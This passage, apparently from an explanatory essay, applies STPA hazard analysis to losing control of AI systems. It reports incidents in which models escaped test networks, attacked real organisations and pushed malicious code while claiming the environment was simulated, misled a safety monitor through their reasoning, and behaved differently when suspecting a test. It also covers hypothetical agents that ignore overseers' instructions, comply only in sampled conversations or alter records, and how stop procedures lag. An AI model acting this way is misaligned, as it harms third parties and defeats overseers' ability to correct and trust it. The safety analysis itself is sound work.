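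Every case involved false information, but correcting it might not have been enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model still took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

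Missing information best explains what Opus 4.7 did. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the attack, 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time it answered that it had permission. Researchers then replayed the attack with extra clues. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's site, from 69% of replays to about 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of that was reading without changing anything. An explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 could have noticed the missing information itself, but it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays.

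Out-of-date information was a smaller factor. The research model's instructions still described a target that had shut down. When Anthropic replayed that situation with a working command for abandoning an impossible task, the model used the command within four turns every time. Mythos 5 also took the year 2026 on the systems it reached as a sign that someone had staged them, perhaps because its training data came from earlier years.

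### Correct feedback, discounted

The fourth fault is the hardest to repair, because better information may not help. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described its evidence as signs of a real system in only 1% of its actions. It attributed the results to a simulation in 72% and did not address whether the system was real in the rest.

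This gap does not prove bias on its own. The separate copies had not read that there was no internet access, and practice networks often include realistic details on purpose. Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 that the network was simulated, and that each tool result was four times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. After one result, the probability of a real network would still be only 4 / (99 + 4), or about 4%. After four independent results, however, it would be

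4⁴ / (99 + 4⁴) = 256 / 355 ≈ 72%

The numbers are invented, and real clues are not independent, since a good simulation would fake many of them together. Still, a controller that weighed the evidence fairly should have become less sure during the run that the network was simulated.

Mythos 5 did the opposite. Shortly after it settled on its plan to publish the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero when it published. The instructions may have justified its initial view, but they do not explain why it became less doubtful as evidence accumulated.

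The research model was more careful and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It found some evidence of a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. But separate copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to a real network, while its own reasoning at the time had treated 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model wrongly concluded again that the network was simulated 75% of the time.

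Anthropic also tested whether a more accurate belief would have changed what Mythos 5 did. In replays, researchers altered a tool result just before the model committed to its plan, making the network look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the change. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet kept it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

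This points to a flaw in how the model chose its actions, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* calls the "control algorithm". A rule such as "continue unless the evidence is conclusive" would fit both of Anthropic's results. If Mythos 5 was following such a rule, its process model was only part of the problem, and more realistic clues would not have stopped it. It would have needed to learn to stop when in doubt.

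### What the operators believed

For a time, Anthropic and Irregular falsely believed, as Mythos 5 did, that the network was isolated, and they passed this belief on through the instructions. In STPA terms, their unsafe control action was starting a hacking exercise while the practice network was connected to the internet.

Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking every possible connection beforehand, watching the logs live or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly might have revealed the problem. It began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The earliest Claude incident dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out some that should have been included. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

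The models' written reasoning could also mislead the people and programs overseeing them. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's statements about being in a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic had made a similar mistake about the models in July, when it took their statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment.

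An earlier training decision had probably made Mythos 5 more dangerous. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. There was weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released that one. As with the ChatGPT update, the benefits were obvious and there was only slight evidence of a risk. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

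Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended. It has added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Network isolation and these monitors, like the shop's check for repeated refunds, apply even when the model is wrong about its situation.

### Whether a model has beliefs at all

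A sceptic could object that "process model" is the wrong term here. Engineers can inspect a brake computer's record of wheel speed, but Mythos 5's answers changed with how researchers phrased the question. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told that the operators would not read its answer. When it gave a small probability of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It is hard to say which answer, if any, reflected what the model believed. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

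The reply is that a process model in STPA needs only states that guide action. An autopilot's altitude reading belongs in its process model because a different reading would make it fly differently, whether or not the autopilot believes anything. The same test works on a language model. Researchers replayed the point at which the research model had recognised a real company, and inserted a sentence at the start of its reasoning. The model stopped its attack in every replay when the sentence stated that the situation was real, in 14% when the sentence was neutral, and in none when it stated that the internet was simulated. In a similar test, Opus 4.7's assumptions about permission also guided its actions.

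This reply is good enough for hazard analysis, but if a belief is whatever guides action, analysts cannot identify it from the model's written reasoning alone. Mythos 5 often changed what it wrote about the network without changing what it did. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. It reports similar results for models from other companies. An analyst who wrote only that "the model believes the network is simulated" would have recorded the model's explanation, which may not be the cause of its actions.

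### Models that suspect a test

In these incidents, models mistook reality for a test. Correctly recognising a test can also cause problems, because a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model took no misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it stated that it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress that suspicion, it took misaligned actions in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though mostly in 5% or fewer. Random alterations had no such effect. Even at its worst, the altered model did no worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic thought recognising a test had mainly reminded the model of its principles.

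A model that recognises a capture-the-flag exercise as a simulation may be more likely to attack. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated.

The networks were in fact simulated, so the test cannot directly show what a model would do if it mistook a real network for a simulated one. The rates are also probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

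Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. That seems sensible given the incidents, in which Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing while it was on the public internet.

### Reading internal states as text

If researchers could inspect a model's beliefs directly, they would not have to rely on what it writes. Between reading its input and writing its output, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to turn these into text.

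The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy, *V*, learns to describe an activation *h* in words, and the other, *R*, learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the difference between *h* and the rebuilt version, *R*(*V*(*h*)). Leaving out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training pushes *V* to include it. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

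In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, such descriptions included the idea of an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

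Anthropic also applied the method to Mythos 5. In 234 actions, the model's written reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the decoded text indicated that the environment was real. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated checkout page while the decoded text described a real one. This could mean that the model had detected that the environment was real, then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion.

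The evidence is at most suggestive, and Anthropic treats it as inconclusive. The decoded text can contain invented content. Other descriptions seemed to show the model justifying its decision to continue, but Anthropic points out that they may only have summarised the argument for continuing that the model was openly writing. For the research model, the same tools showed no sign of a hidden belief that its surroundings were real.

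Such tools may become more necessary as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey leads Anthropic's work on understanding models' internal processes, which has shifted from trying to explain them completely to uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of Anthropic's monitors already work by turning activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could also become less reliable if developers rewarded models for activations that looked harmless, because the models might learn to produce activations that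 translate into harmless text without behaving any better.

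## AI agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency

People can be wrong about the AI they oversee, just as the models in Anthropic's incidents were wrong about the networks around them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett et al., 2025) examines how this happens. It places the AI inside the controlled process, makes a human the controller, and lists ways the human could lose control. The paper then applies the list to a hypothetical agent that reads suspects' chats for a national intelligence agency and flags bomb threats. The example therefore shows how to use the list but provides no evidence from a working system.

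### Controller or controlled process

Many agents, like the online shop's language model, are controllers in one loop and controlled processes in another, so analysts have to decide which loop to examine. Carlucci and colleagues show both loops in one diagram, where people direct a coding agent and the agent changes a company's software.

For the chat-monitoring agent, the choice changes which commands analysts examine in step three. The examples in the first column below are illustrative, and those in the second follow the approach of Barrett and colleagues.

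| | AI as controller | AI in the controlled process |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The agent flags a conversation | The overseers update, restrict or withdraw the agent |
| Unsafe control action | The agent does not flag a conversation in which people are planning an attack | The overseers leave the agent in service when it is missing threats |
| Process model | What the agent assumes about the people in the chat | What the overseers assume about the agent |

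The agent's flags are arguably not commands, because Leveson and Thomas associate control with authority and purposeful decisions, and the agent has no authority over the intelligence officer who receives them. The case for treating the agent as a controller would be much stronger if it could send police to an address.

The choice may also matter less than it seems. Analysts who mistake a command for feedback will overlook it in step three, but Leveson and Thomas expect them to find the same problems in step four, when they ask why feedback was missing or late. In this example, analysts would find a missed flag when they looked for faults in the controlled process.

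Barrett and colleagues suggest that people might be able to control an AI that thinks faster and knows more than they do, since a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands of people who are collectively far more capable. They note that engineers have applied STPA to such organisations. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI may differ greatly from human staff in its speed and in how widely it can deceive.

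### A catalogue of control arrangements

Barrett and colleagues sketch several basic arrangements, called archetypes. A person may control an AI directly or control a larger system that contains one. An automated controller may stand between the person and the process, or an AI may help the person decide what to do. Several control loops can interact, in layers, with managers and regulators above the operators, or side by side in different organisations. In another arrangement, a person or an AI tries to subvert the controls.

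The same AI can be part of different control loops over its lifetime, because the people who design it may not be the ones who operate, update or retire it.

The paper analyses only one simple arrangement in detail, in which a human controls a process that contains an AI, and only while the system is operating. An actuator carries the human's commands to the process, and a sensor carries information back. Barrett and colleagues suggest that safety specialists could build a shared table of causes for each of the other arrangements. An analyst with a complicated system could then use the table that matched each of its control loops.

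### The table of causes

Each row of the paper's table describes one way to lose control, giving the command, what went wrong with it, the cause, and the property of AI behind that cause. The rows apply to any product. For example, the hazard is always that the system has not met "safety constraint X", a placeholder that the analyst replaces with a real constraint. The table below summarises some of the causes in the paper.

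| Part of the loop | Property of the AI | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | It acts faster than people | The overseers have to act on predictions, which are often poor |
| Decision rule | It reasons more broadly and deeply than people | The overseers intervene at the wrong time |
| Decision rule | It is valuable to its owners | The overseers know they should withdraw it but depend on it |
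| Process model | Its capabilities change or are hard to see | The overseers rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system |
| Actuator | It acts autonomously | It treats a genuine command as coming from an impostor |
| Sensor | It is opaque or deceptive | The overseers receive partial or false information |
| Delays | It acts faster than people | A correction takes effect too late |

The overseers' process model can overestimate or underestimate the AI's abilities. If they overestimate the AI, they may give it a task it cannot do, and there may be nobody ready to take over.

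Someone responsible for a particular system starts with the effect and uses the table to look for causes. A regulator might instead start with a property such as deception and look up everything it could affect, because reducing deception might prevent several kinds of accident.

Barrett and colleagues recommend the first direction for hazard analysis, citing a newer way to carry out step four. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) starts with four broad classes of scenario, based on whether the controller had adequate information and whether its command had the intended effect. Analysts build scenarios by filling in the blanks in standard sentences, and add detail only if they have not yet found a solution. Thomas reports that engineers found overlooked scenarios every time they tried this approach, but that it takes longer to learn.

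### Using the table as a list of prompts

An analyst uses the table in step four, after writing down an unsafe control action such as "The overseers leave the agent in service when it is missing threats". The analyst then finds the rows about missing commands and considers whether each cause could arise in this agency.

One row lists dependence on the AI as the reason a command is missing. Using it, the analyst might find that the officers who used to read the chats have moved to other jobs, so nobody would be monitoring the chats if the agency withdrew the agent. The agency would then need to keep enough trained officers to cover the most urgent cases by hand.

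In another row, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and the overseers do not know this. Extra officers would not help, because the overseers would see no reason to call on them. The overseers would need a way to find out what the agent was failing to flag.

The prompts are useful because analysts may know a lot about intelligence work and little about AI, or the reverse. However, the table includes only causes particularly relevant to AI, so an analyst who relied on it alone could miss an ordinary network fault that stopped messages from reaching the agent.

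### The monitoring system

In the example, a messaging company gives the agency access to the chat groups of several terrorism suspects under a legal intercept. The AI agent can search the internet, news feeds and other intelligence data, which helps it understand euphemisms. When it detects a bomb threat, it alerts an intelligence officer. The system boundary includes the agent, the officer and the people who oversee the monitoring.

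The analysis has one loss and one hazard:

- L-1: A bomb explodes in a crowded area.
- H-1: There is a bomb threat that nobody has identified.

This list is too short. It omits the harm to people affected by false alarms, whom one of the paper's own scenarios mentions, and the privacy of innocent people in the chat groups. *Unsafe at any AUC* raises the concern that translating social and ethical harms into the language of safety engineering could narrow people's view of them, but STPA does not require such a narrow list. The agency could add "An innocent person comes under suspicion" as a second loss and "An officer is acting on a false alarm" as a second hazard. It would then have to confront a conflict between the two hazards, because making the agent more sensitive would reduce the first and increase the second.

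In the control structure, the overseers are above the monitoring system, which includes the intelligence officer. The overseers can update the agent, make it more or less sensitive to particular terms, add or exclude terms, or require extra screening before officers act on a flag. Other people carry out these commands, so the actuator is human.

People also serve as the sensor. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and the overseers can compare the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

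Sampling is a weak check when threats are rare. Suppose the agent leaves a million conversations unflagged and ten of them contain real threats. If staff read 1,000 at random, the chance that they find at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

They would have to read 100,000 to raise it to about 65%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the second source of feedback matters. The agency could also plant fake threats among the conversations, although an agent that recognised them as tests might treat them differently from real ones.

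### Unsafe control actions by the overseers

Barrett and colleagues give one unsafe control action for each of the four kinds.

| Kind | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The overseers do not withdraw or modify an inadequate agent |
| Wrongly given | The overseers update the agent when it does not need an update, which may cause new errors |
| Too late | The overseers withdraw or modify an inadequate agent too late |
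| Wrong duration | The overseers believe that a withdrawn agent is safe and put it back into service |

The last entry includes a belief, which belongs in step four because it is one possible cause. A better version would be "The overseers put the agent back into service when it still misses threats". Analysts could then consider other causes, such as pressure from officers who need the agent back.

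### One scenario for each part of the loop

Barrett and colleagues stop at the scenarios. The remedies suggested here are illustrations of the constraints that an agency might derive from them.

**Decision rule.** A staff member checks a sample of conversations but miscalculates the agent's error rate. As a result, the overseers make the wrong change or none at all. The sample is accurate, so collecting more conversations might not help. The agency could instead decide in advance how to calculate the rate and have a second person check the calculation.

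The overseers' process model can become outdated when suspects adopt new coded language and the agent starts to miss threats. The overseers still rely on the agent's earlier performance, so they see no reason to intervene. The agency would need to repeat its tests with recent language, even if the agent had not changed.

**Actuator and delays.** When the overseers decide to update the monitoring, the change has to be tested and approved. Until it takes effect, the agent misses conversations that use the new language. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume an earlier command has worked, especially if they receive no confirmation. Confirmation would correct that assumption but would not shorten the delay, so officers might have to read the affected chats themselves.

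**Controlled process.** The overseers tell the agent to flag every use of a certain term. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the officers with false alarms, so it ignores the instruction. The overseers check samples, notice that flags are missing, and force the agent to comply. The officers then receive so many alerts that they may overlook a real threat.

The agent's judgement was better than the overseers' in this scenario, and Leveson and Thomas accept that disobedience is sometimes right. A pilot may disobey air traffic control to keep an aircraft safe. But the pilot can explain the decision over the radio, and this agent did not tell the overseers why flags were missing. The agency could require the agent to report the expected number of false alarms before the instruction takes effect, and leave the decision to the overseers.

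In another scenario, the agent has learned to value privacy highly and avoids flagging conversations when a flag would identify someone. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a fault because it hides threats. If the agency had listed privacy as something to protect, it would have had to decide how to balance privacy against detecting threats before deploying the agent.

**Sensor.** The agent predicts which conversations staff will check and follows its instructions only in those. Staff accurately report what they see, but their samples make the agent look more compliant than it is. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with aircraft brakes, in which a sensor correctly reports that a locked wheel is not turning although the aircraft is still moving. The agency could choose samples at random, using a system that the agent cannot access. Barrett and colleagues also consider an agent that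 alters the recorded conversations, which staff could detect by comparing them with the messaging company's originals.

### How control weakens before an accident

Most of these scenarios could continue for months without an attack. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson's work, explain that control often weakens gradually. People become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and their process models become outdated as the system changes. Weaknesses can then accumulate until one event exposes them together. If investigators fix only that event's immediate cause, the other weaknesses remain.

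Barrett and colleagues also warn that people may relax a safety rule too early because there have been no accidents. Suppose an attack gets past good oversight once every 100 years on average, and past weak oversight once every ten years. The chance of a year without such an attack is about 99% with good oversight and 90% with weak oversight, so one quiet year is very weak evidence of which kind the agency has. Even the chance of five quiet years in a row is 95% with good oversight and 61% with weak oversight.

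Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits and a procedure for checking the effects of any change to the system. For the monitoring agent, auditors might look at how long updates take, how many samples staff check and whether anyone has compared the flags with outside intelligence. These measures can get worse well before the agency misses an attack. Carlucci and colleagues apply similar reasoning to routine work inside an AI company.

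### What the analysis leaves out

The table covers one human-led loop in one phase of a system's life. It leaves out collusion between AI agents, interactions between separate systems, processes in which several agents work together, and AI that advises the controller or takes that role itself. Managers and regulators appear only as a source of rules for the overseers. Barrett and colleagues suggest why those rules may be missing, for example because AI develops faster than regulation, but they do not analyse the managers' and regulators' own control loops. The paper lists AI that changes through online learning as a cause, but does not analyse the loops in which people develop and update a system.

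Barrett and colleagues also exclude people who deliberately subvert the controls, an awkward omission for a system that monitors suspected terrorists. In the analysis, the suspects' new coded language is a change in the agent's surroundings, but it could also be a deliberate response to the monitoring. An agency would probably also need a security analysis, because suspects might keep adapting after each update.

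The paper reports that the framework was "straightforward to apply" and that many of the table's rows suited the example. This is weak evidence because the same researchers wrote the table and invented the example. They did not compare the framework with any other, and they do not claim that it is the best or that it finds every hazard. A fairer test would give two groups of analysts the same system, but only one group the table, and compare the scenarios they found.

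Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the framework can describe every way of losing control of far more capable AI, including systems that nobody could control.

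## A coding agent inside an AI company

AI companies use their own models as coding agents, which can edit the companies' software and sometimes the systems that test and monitor the agents. Carlucci and colleagues analysed such an agent in June 2026. Their analysis covers a whole company, including the engineers who give the agent tasks, the staff who review its code, the software that monitors it and the managers who set the rules. Barrett and colleagues had earlier analysed a single loop with a human in charge.

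The paper defines loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company that needs a week to undo a change has lost control if the change does serious harm within a day.

The researchers used STPA and two related methods, one to look for gaps in published plans and the other to examine how safeguards could weaken through ordinary work. They argue that the three methods together find risks that tests of the model would miss.

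### A company assembled from public documents

The company in the analysis is fictional. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed it from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with system cards, risk reports, research on controlling AI and the laws that apply to such companies.

The deployment analysed here includes substantial safeguards, so that the analysis can show what risks would remain. People review the agents' code before it enters the shared codebase, and unusual commands need human approval. At least some agents work in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. A language model reads the agents' sessions, including their written reasoning, and flags some for review. Software then filters and summarises the flagged cases, and a small team examines a few of them.

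According to public sources that Carlucci and colleagues collected, OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and escalated about 1,000 moderately serious cases in five months, or six to seven a day. Anthropic described a capacity to review roughly 30 summaries a week.

These documents describe how companies intend to work, which may differ from what their staff do. The researchers had no operational data and did not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice. The fictional company may also look better organised than any real one, because it combines the parts that different companies chose to describe.

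### Missing controllers in published plans

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming introduced in a 2015 MIT thesis, examines a system that exists only as a plan. It starts from a "concept of operations", a document that sets out who controls what, which commands they may give and what feedback they receive. Analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility and how the controllers coordinate.

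AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the frameworks, risk reports and laws. They turned it into a table of 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. They marked anything the sources did not specify as "absent" instead of guessing.

This produced about 50 possible gaps or inconsistencies. The sources describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, so most of the items in that area ask whether a safeguard is adequate, for example whether reviewers have enough time for the volume of code. The sources are much vaguer about who makes and maintains the rules. Four control actions have no named controller at all:

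- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the agent may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting the model, or switching to a weaker but more trusted one
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The published frameworks do assign some responsibilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework also commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But this commitment is made in the company's name, so an analyst drawing a control structure would still need to know who gives the order to stop.

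The sources describe how access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes apply their rules, but not who writes those rules. If an engineer asks for one extra permitted command each month, and each request is reasonable, the list will have 24 additions after two years. Code reviewers see one change at a time and have no reason to object to any of them, and nobody is responsible for judging the list as a whole.

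Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but their sources name nobody with matching authority to reduce a model's use. The gap may be narrower than the paper suggests, because one row of its table gives the same officer power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling. However, the sources still name nobody who can withdraw a model that engineers are already using.

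A company could reply that it has assigned all these tasks but not published the details. Carlucci and colleagues accept this. They object that outsiders cannot check, not that the responsibilities are missing in practice. The objection is fair for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which California law requires. Naming the responsible role, but not the person, would probably reveal little to an attacker.

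The second stage of STECA compares the plan with other evidence, such as operational research and whistleblowers' accounts. The researchers classified each requirement as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, or impossible for anyone outside the company to assess. Each requirement in the third group becomes a request for disclosure. The paper does not give totals for the three groups, so it is hard to judge how much of the plan the evidence supports.

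OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) has since partly answered the question of who can pause a model. It explains that the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. This is much clearer than leaving the authority unnamed, but each of the three teams might assume that another is dealing with the alert. Carlucci and colleagues include this problem, "diffusion of responsibility", among their loss scenarios.

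### From mismatched safeguards to a late stop

For the STPA, the researchers drew the system boundary around the company and named six losses: intellectual property, ethical integrity, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They focused on intellectual property and human control. All six are losses to the company, not to the public. The researchers acknowledge that this seems to understate the stakes, but they treat society as a separate, higher-level system because combining the two would make the analysis too diffuse.

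The eight hazards, in simpler words, are:

| Hazard | State of the system |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires |
| H-2 | AI-written work enters the company's systems without an effective independent check |
| H-3 | Critical monitoring data reach people only after automated filtering |
| H-4 | The safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy |
| H-5 | The agent has a task beyond what the company has validated it for |
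| H-6 | The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene |
| H-7 | The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to assess it |
| H-8 | Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or rollback |

This company's normal operation is close to H-3, because software filters most of the alerts before anyone reads them. The corresponding constraint requires the company to give overseers access to data that software has not filtered or interpreted, though people do not have to read everything.

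The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team that oversees the agent, a software engineer who gives it tasks, and the agent itself, which changes the codebase. Together they can issue seven commands, from which the researchers derived 22 unsafe control actions. Both the engineer and the safety team can stop an instance (one running copy) of the agent.

The paper uses H-4 as its main example. If the safeguards fall behind the model, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they cover. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and keep the model off until the safeguards have been revalidated.

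The researchers then trace H-4 to a command, UCA-4.3a, in which the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced dangerous or harmful output. For instance, a company might replace its coding model with one that works for hours without supervision, but keep a stopping procedure designed for a model that paused every few minutes. Even if the procedure worked exactly as before, it would be too slow for the new model.

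The paper's table does not link UCA-4.3a to H-6, although H-6 describes a late stop more directly than H-4 does. The wording of UCA-4.3a also fits poorly with another entry. Under that entry, it is unsafe not to stop an agent that is producing harmful output, but under UCA-4.3a it is too late to stop the agent once it has produced some. Taken literally, the two entries leave the safety team almost no time to act. A more useful context would be "after the agent's harmful changes have entered the shared codebase", which would give engineers a deadline to design for.

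Two loss scenarios explain why the order might come late. In one, the safety team correctly sees that it should stop the agent, but the company's approval procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team. Faster monitoring would not speed up approval, and letting the person on duty stop the agent without permission would not help if the warning had not reached them.

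Neither remedy would work in another of the paper's scenarios, where the agent's harmful output has already passed into automated systems by the time the order to stop the agent arrives. The team stops the agent, but those systems keep using what it wrote. The company would need to hold new code back until monitoring had finished, or be able to remove it from everything that had used it.

The analysis also lists stopping an agent that is working normally as an unsafe control action, because the stop may interrupt a job between deleting the old version of something and creating the new one. False alarms could also make staff slower to give or obey the next order to stop. A company that automates stops because they come too late has to accept more of these errors or improve its alerts.

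The analysis of H-4 has a conspicuous gap because none of the seven commands releases a new model or updates the monitoring. Nobody in the diagram can directly create or fix the mismatch. The closest command lets the engineer change the agent's permissions. Carlucci and colleagues kept the diagram simple on purpose, but an analyst using it inside a real company would need to add whoever chooses the model and whoever maintains its safeguards.

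The researchers also used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked. A separate instance of the model then grouped these into broader types, of which the paper lists 35. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model may have affected which scenarios they considered, and they call the list a set of candidates. They did not rank the candidates because they had no data on how often failures occur.

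### How much an agent can do before it stops

Suppose a coding agent takes one action every five seconds. The rate is invented, but it shows why a delay that is reasonable for people may be long for an agent. The fictional company's monitoring takes about 30 minutes to bring a problem to a reviewer. In that time, the agent could take

30 × 60 / 5 = 360 actions

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At the same rate, the agent could take

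35 / 5 = 7 actions

The 30-minute delay runs from the end of an interaction with the agent until a person reviews it. The 35-second delay starts only once a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job. A company could have both delays, one after the other, so these figures don't show that OpenAI cut the delay from 360 actions to seven.

OpenAI's August account fills in some of the time between. The table puts its stages beside the delay in the fictional company.

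| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Stated time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review in the fictional company | An interaction ends | A person reviews it | About 30 minutes | 360 |
| OpenAI: alert | Monitoring picks up concerning activity | The alert goes out | 30 minutes (target) | 360 |
| OpenAI: decision | The teams receive the alert | They rule out a problem or pause the activity | 30 minutes | 360 |
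| OpenAI: halt | Someone decides to stop the job | The model's output stops | 35 seconds | 7 |

If every OpenAI stage took its full time, the agent would take 727 actions between the first sign of trouble and the halt. Only seven of them would fall in the last 35 seconds, so even an instant halt would reduce the total by only about 1%. Most alerts may well go through the stages faster, and OpenAI may have changed the first two limits since August. The calculation also excludes anything the agent did before the monitoring detected trouble.

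That last omission could be large in the fictional company, where monitoring begins after an interaction ends. An agent that worked for two hours would take 1,440 actions before monitoring began. OpenAI's newer monitoring starts earlier, with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

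The 35-second limit applies to research jobs, such as training and evaluation, whereas Carlucci and colleagues studied an agent that engineers use in their daily work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research and internal deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

Control Room stops a job by blocking its requests to the model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system marks the job as stopped, and the software that runs the model checks for this mark when the job next requests output. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

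If Control Room breaks down, the model's output stops, which engineers call failing closed. This removes one of the paper's loss scenarios, in which a technical fault prevents a stop order from getting through, though neither design can undo what an agent has already done. A fault in Control Room could also interrupt a lot of harmless research.

A fast response to an alert can matter little if the shutdown fails, as an incident in September 2026 shows. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a research model within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. At one action every five seconds, the model would have taken up to 216 actions before the acknowledgement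 and about 1,800 after it.

Even an instant alert would have saved at most 15 minutes, compared with the two and a half hours lost after the shutdown failed. Someone needed to check that the shutdown had worked. In STPA terms, the people responsible either lacked feedback on their own control action or had it and did not respond, though TechSpot's account leaves unclear which.

Carlucci and colleagues propose a constraint for when the agent outpaces its overseers: slow it down, or hold its output until they catch up. Limiting the agent to 20 actions in 30 minutes, or one every 90 seconds, would make it 18 times slower. Holding the output is more practical for code, which can wait in a separate copy until someone approves it. It would not work for a command that immediately changes a live system, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

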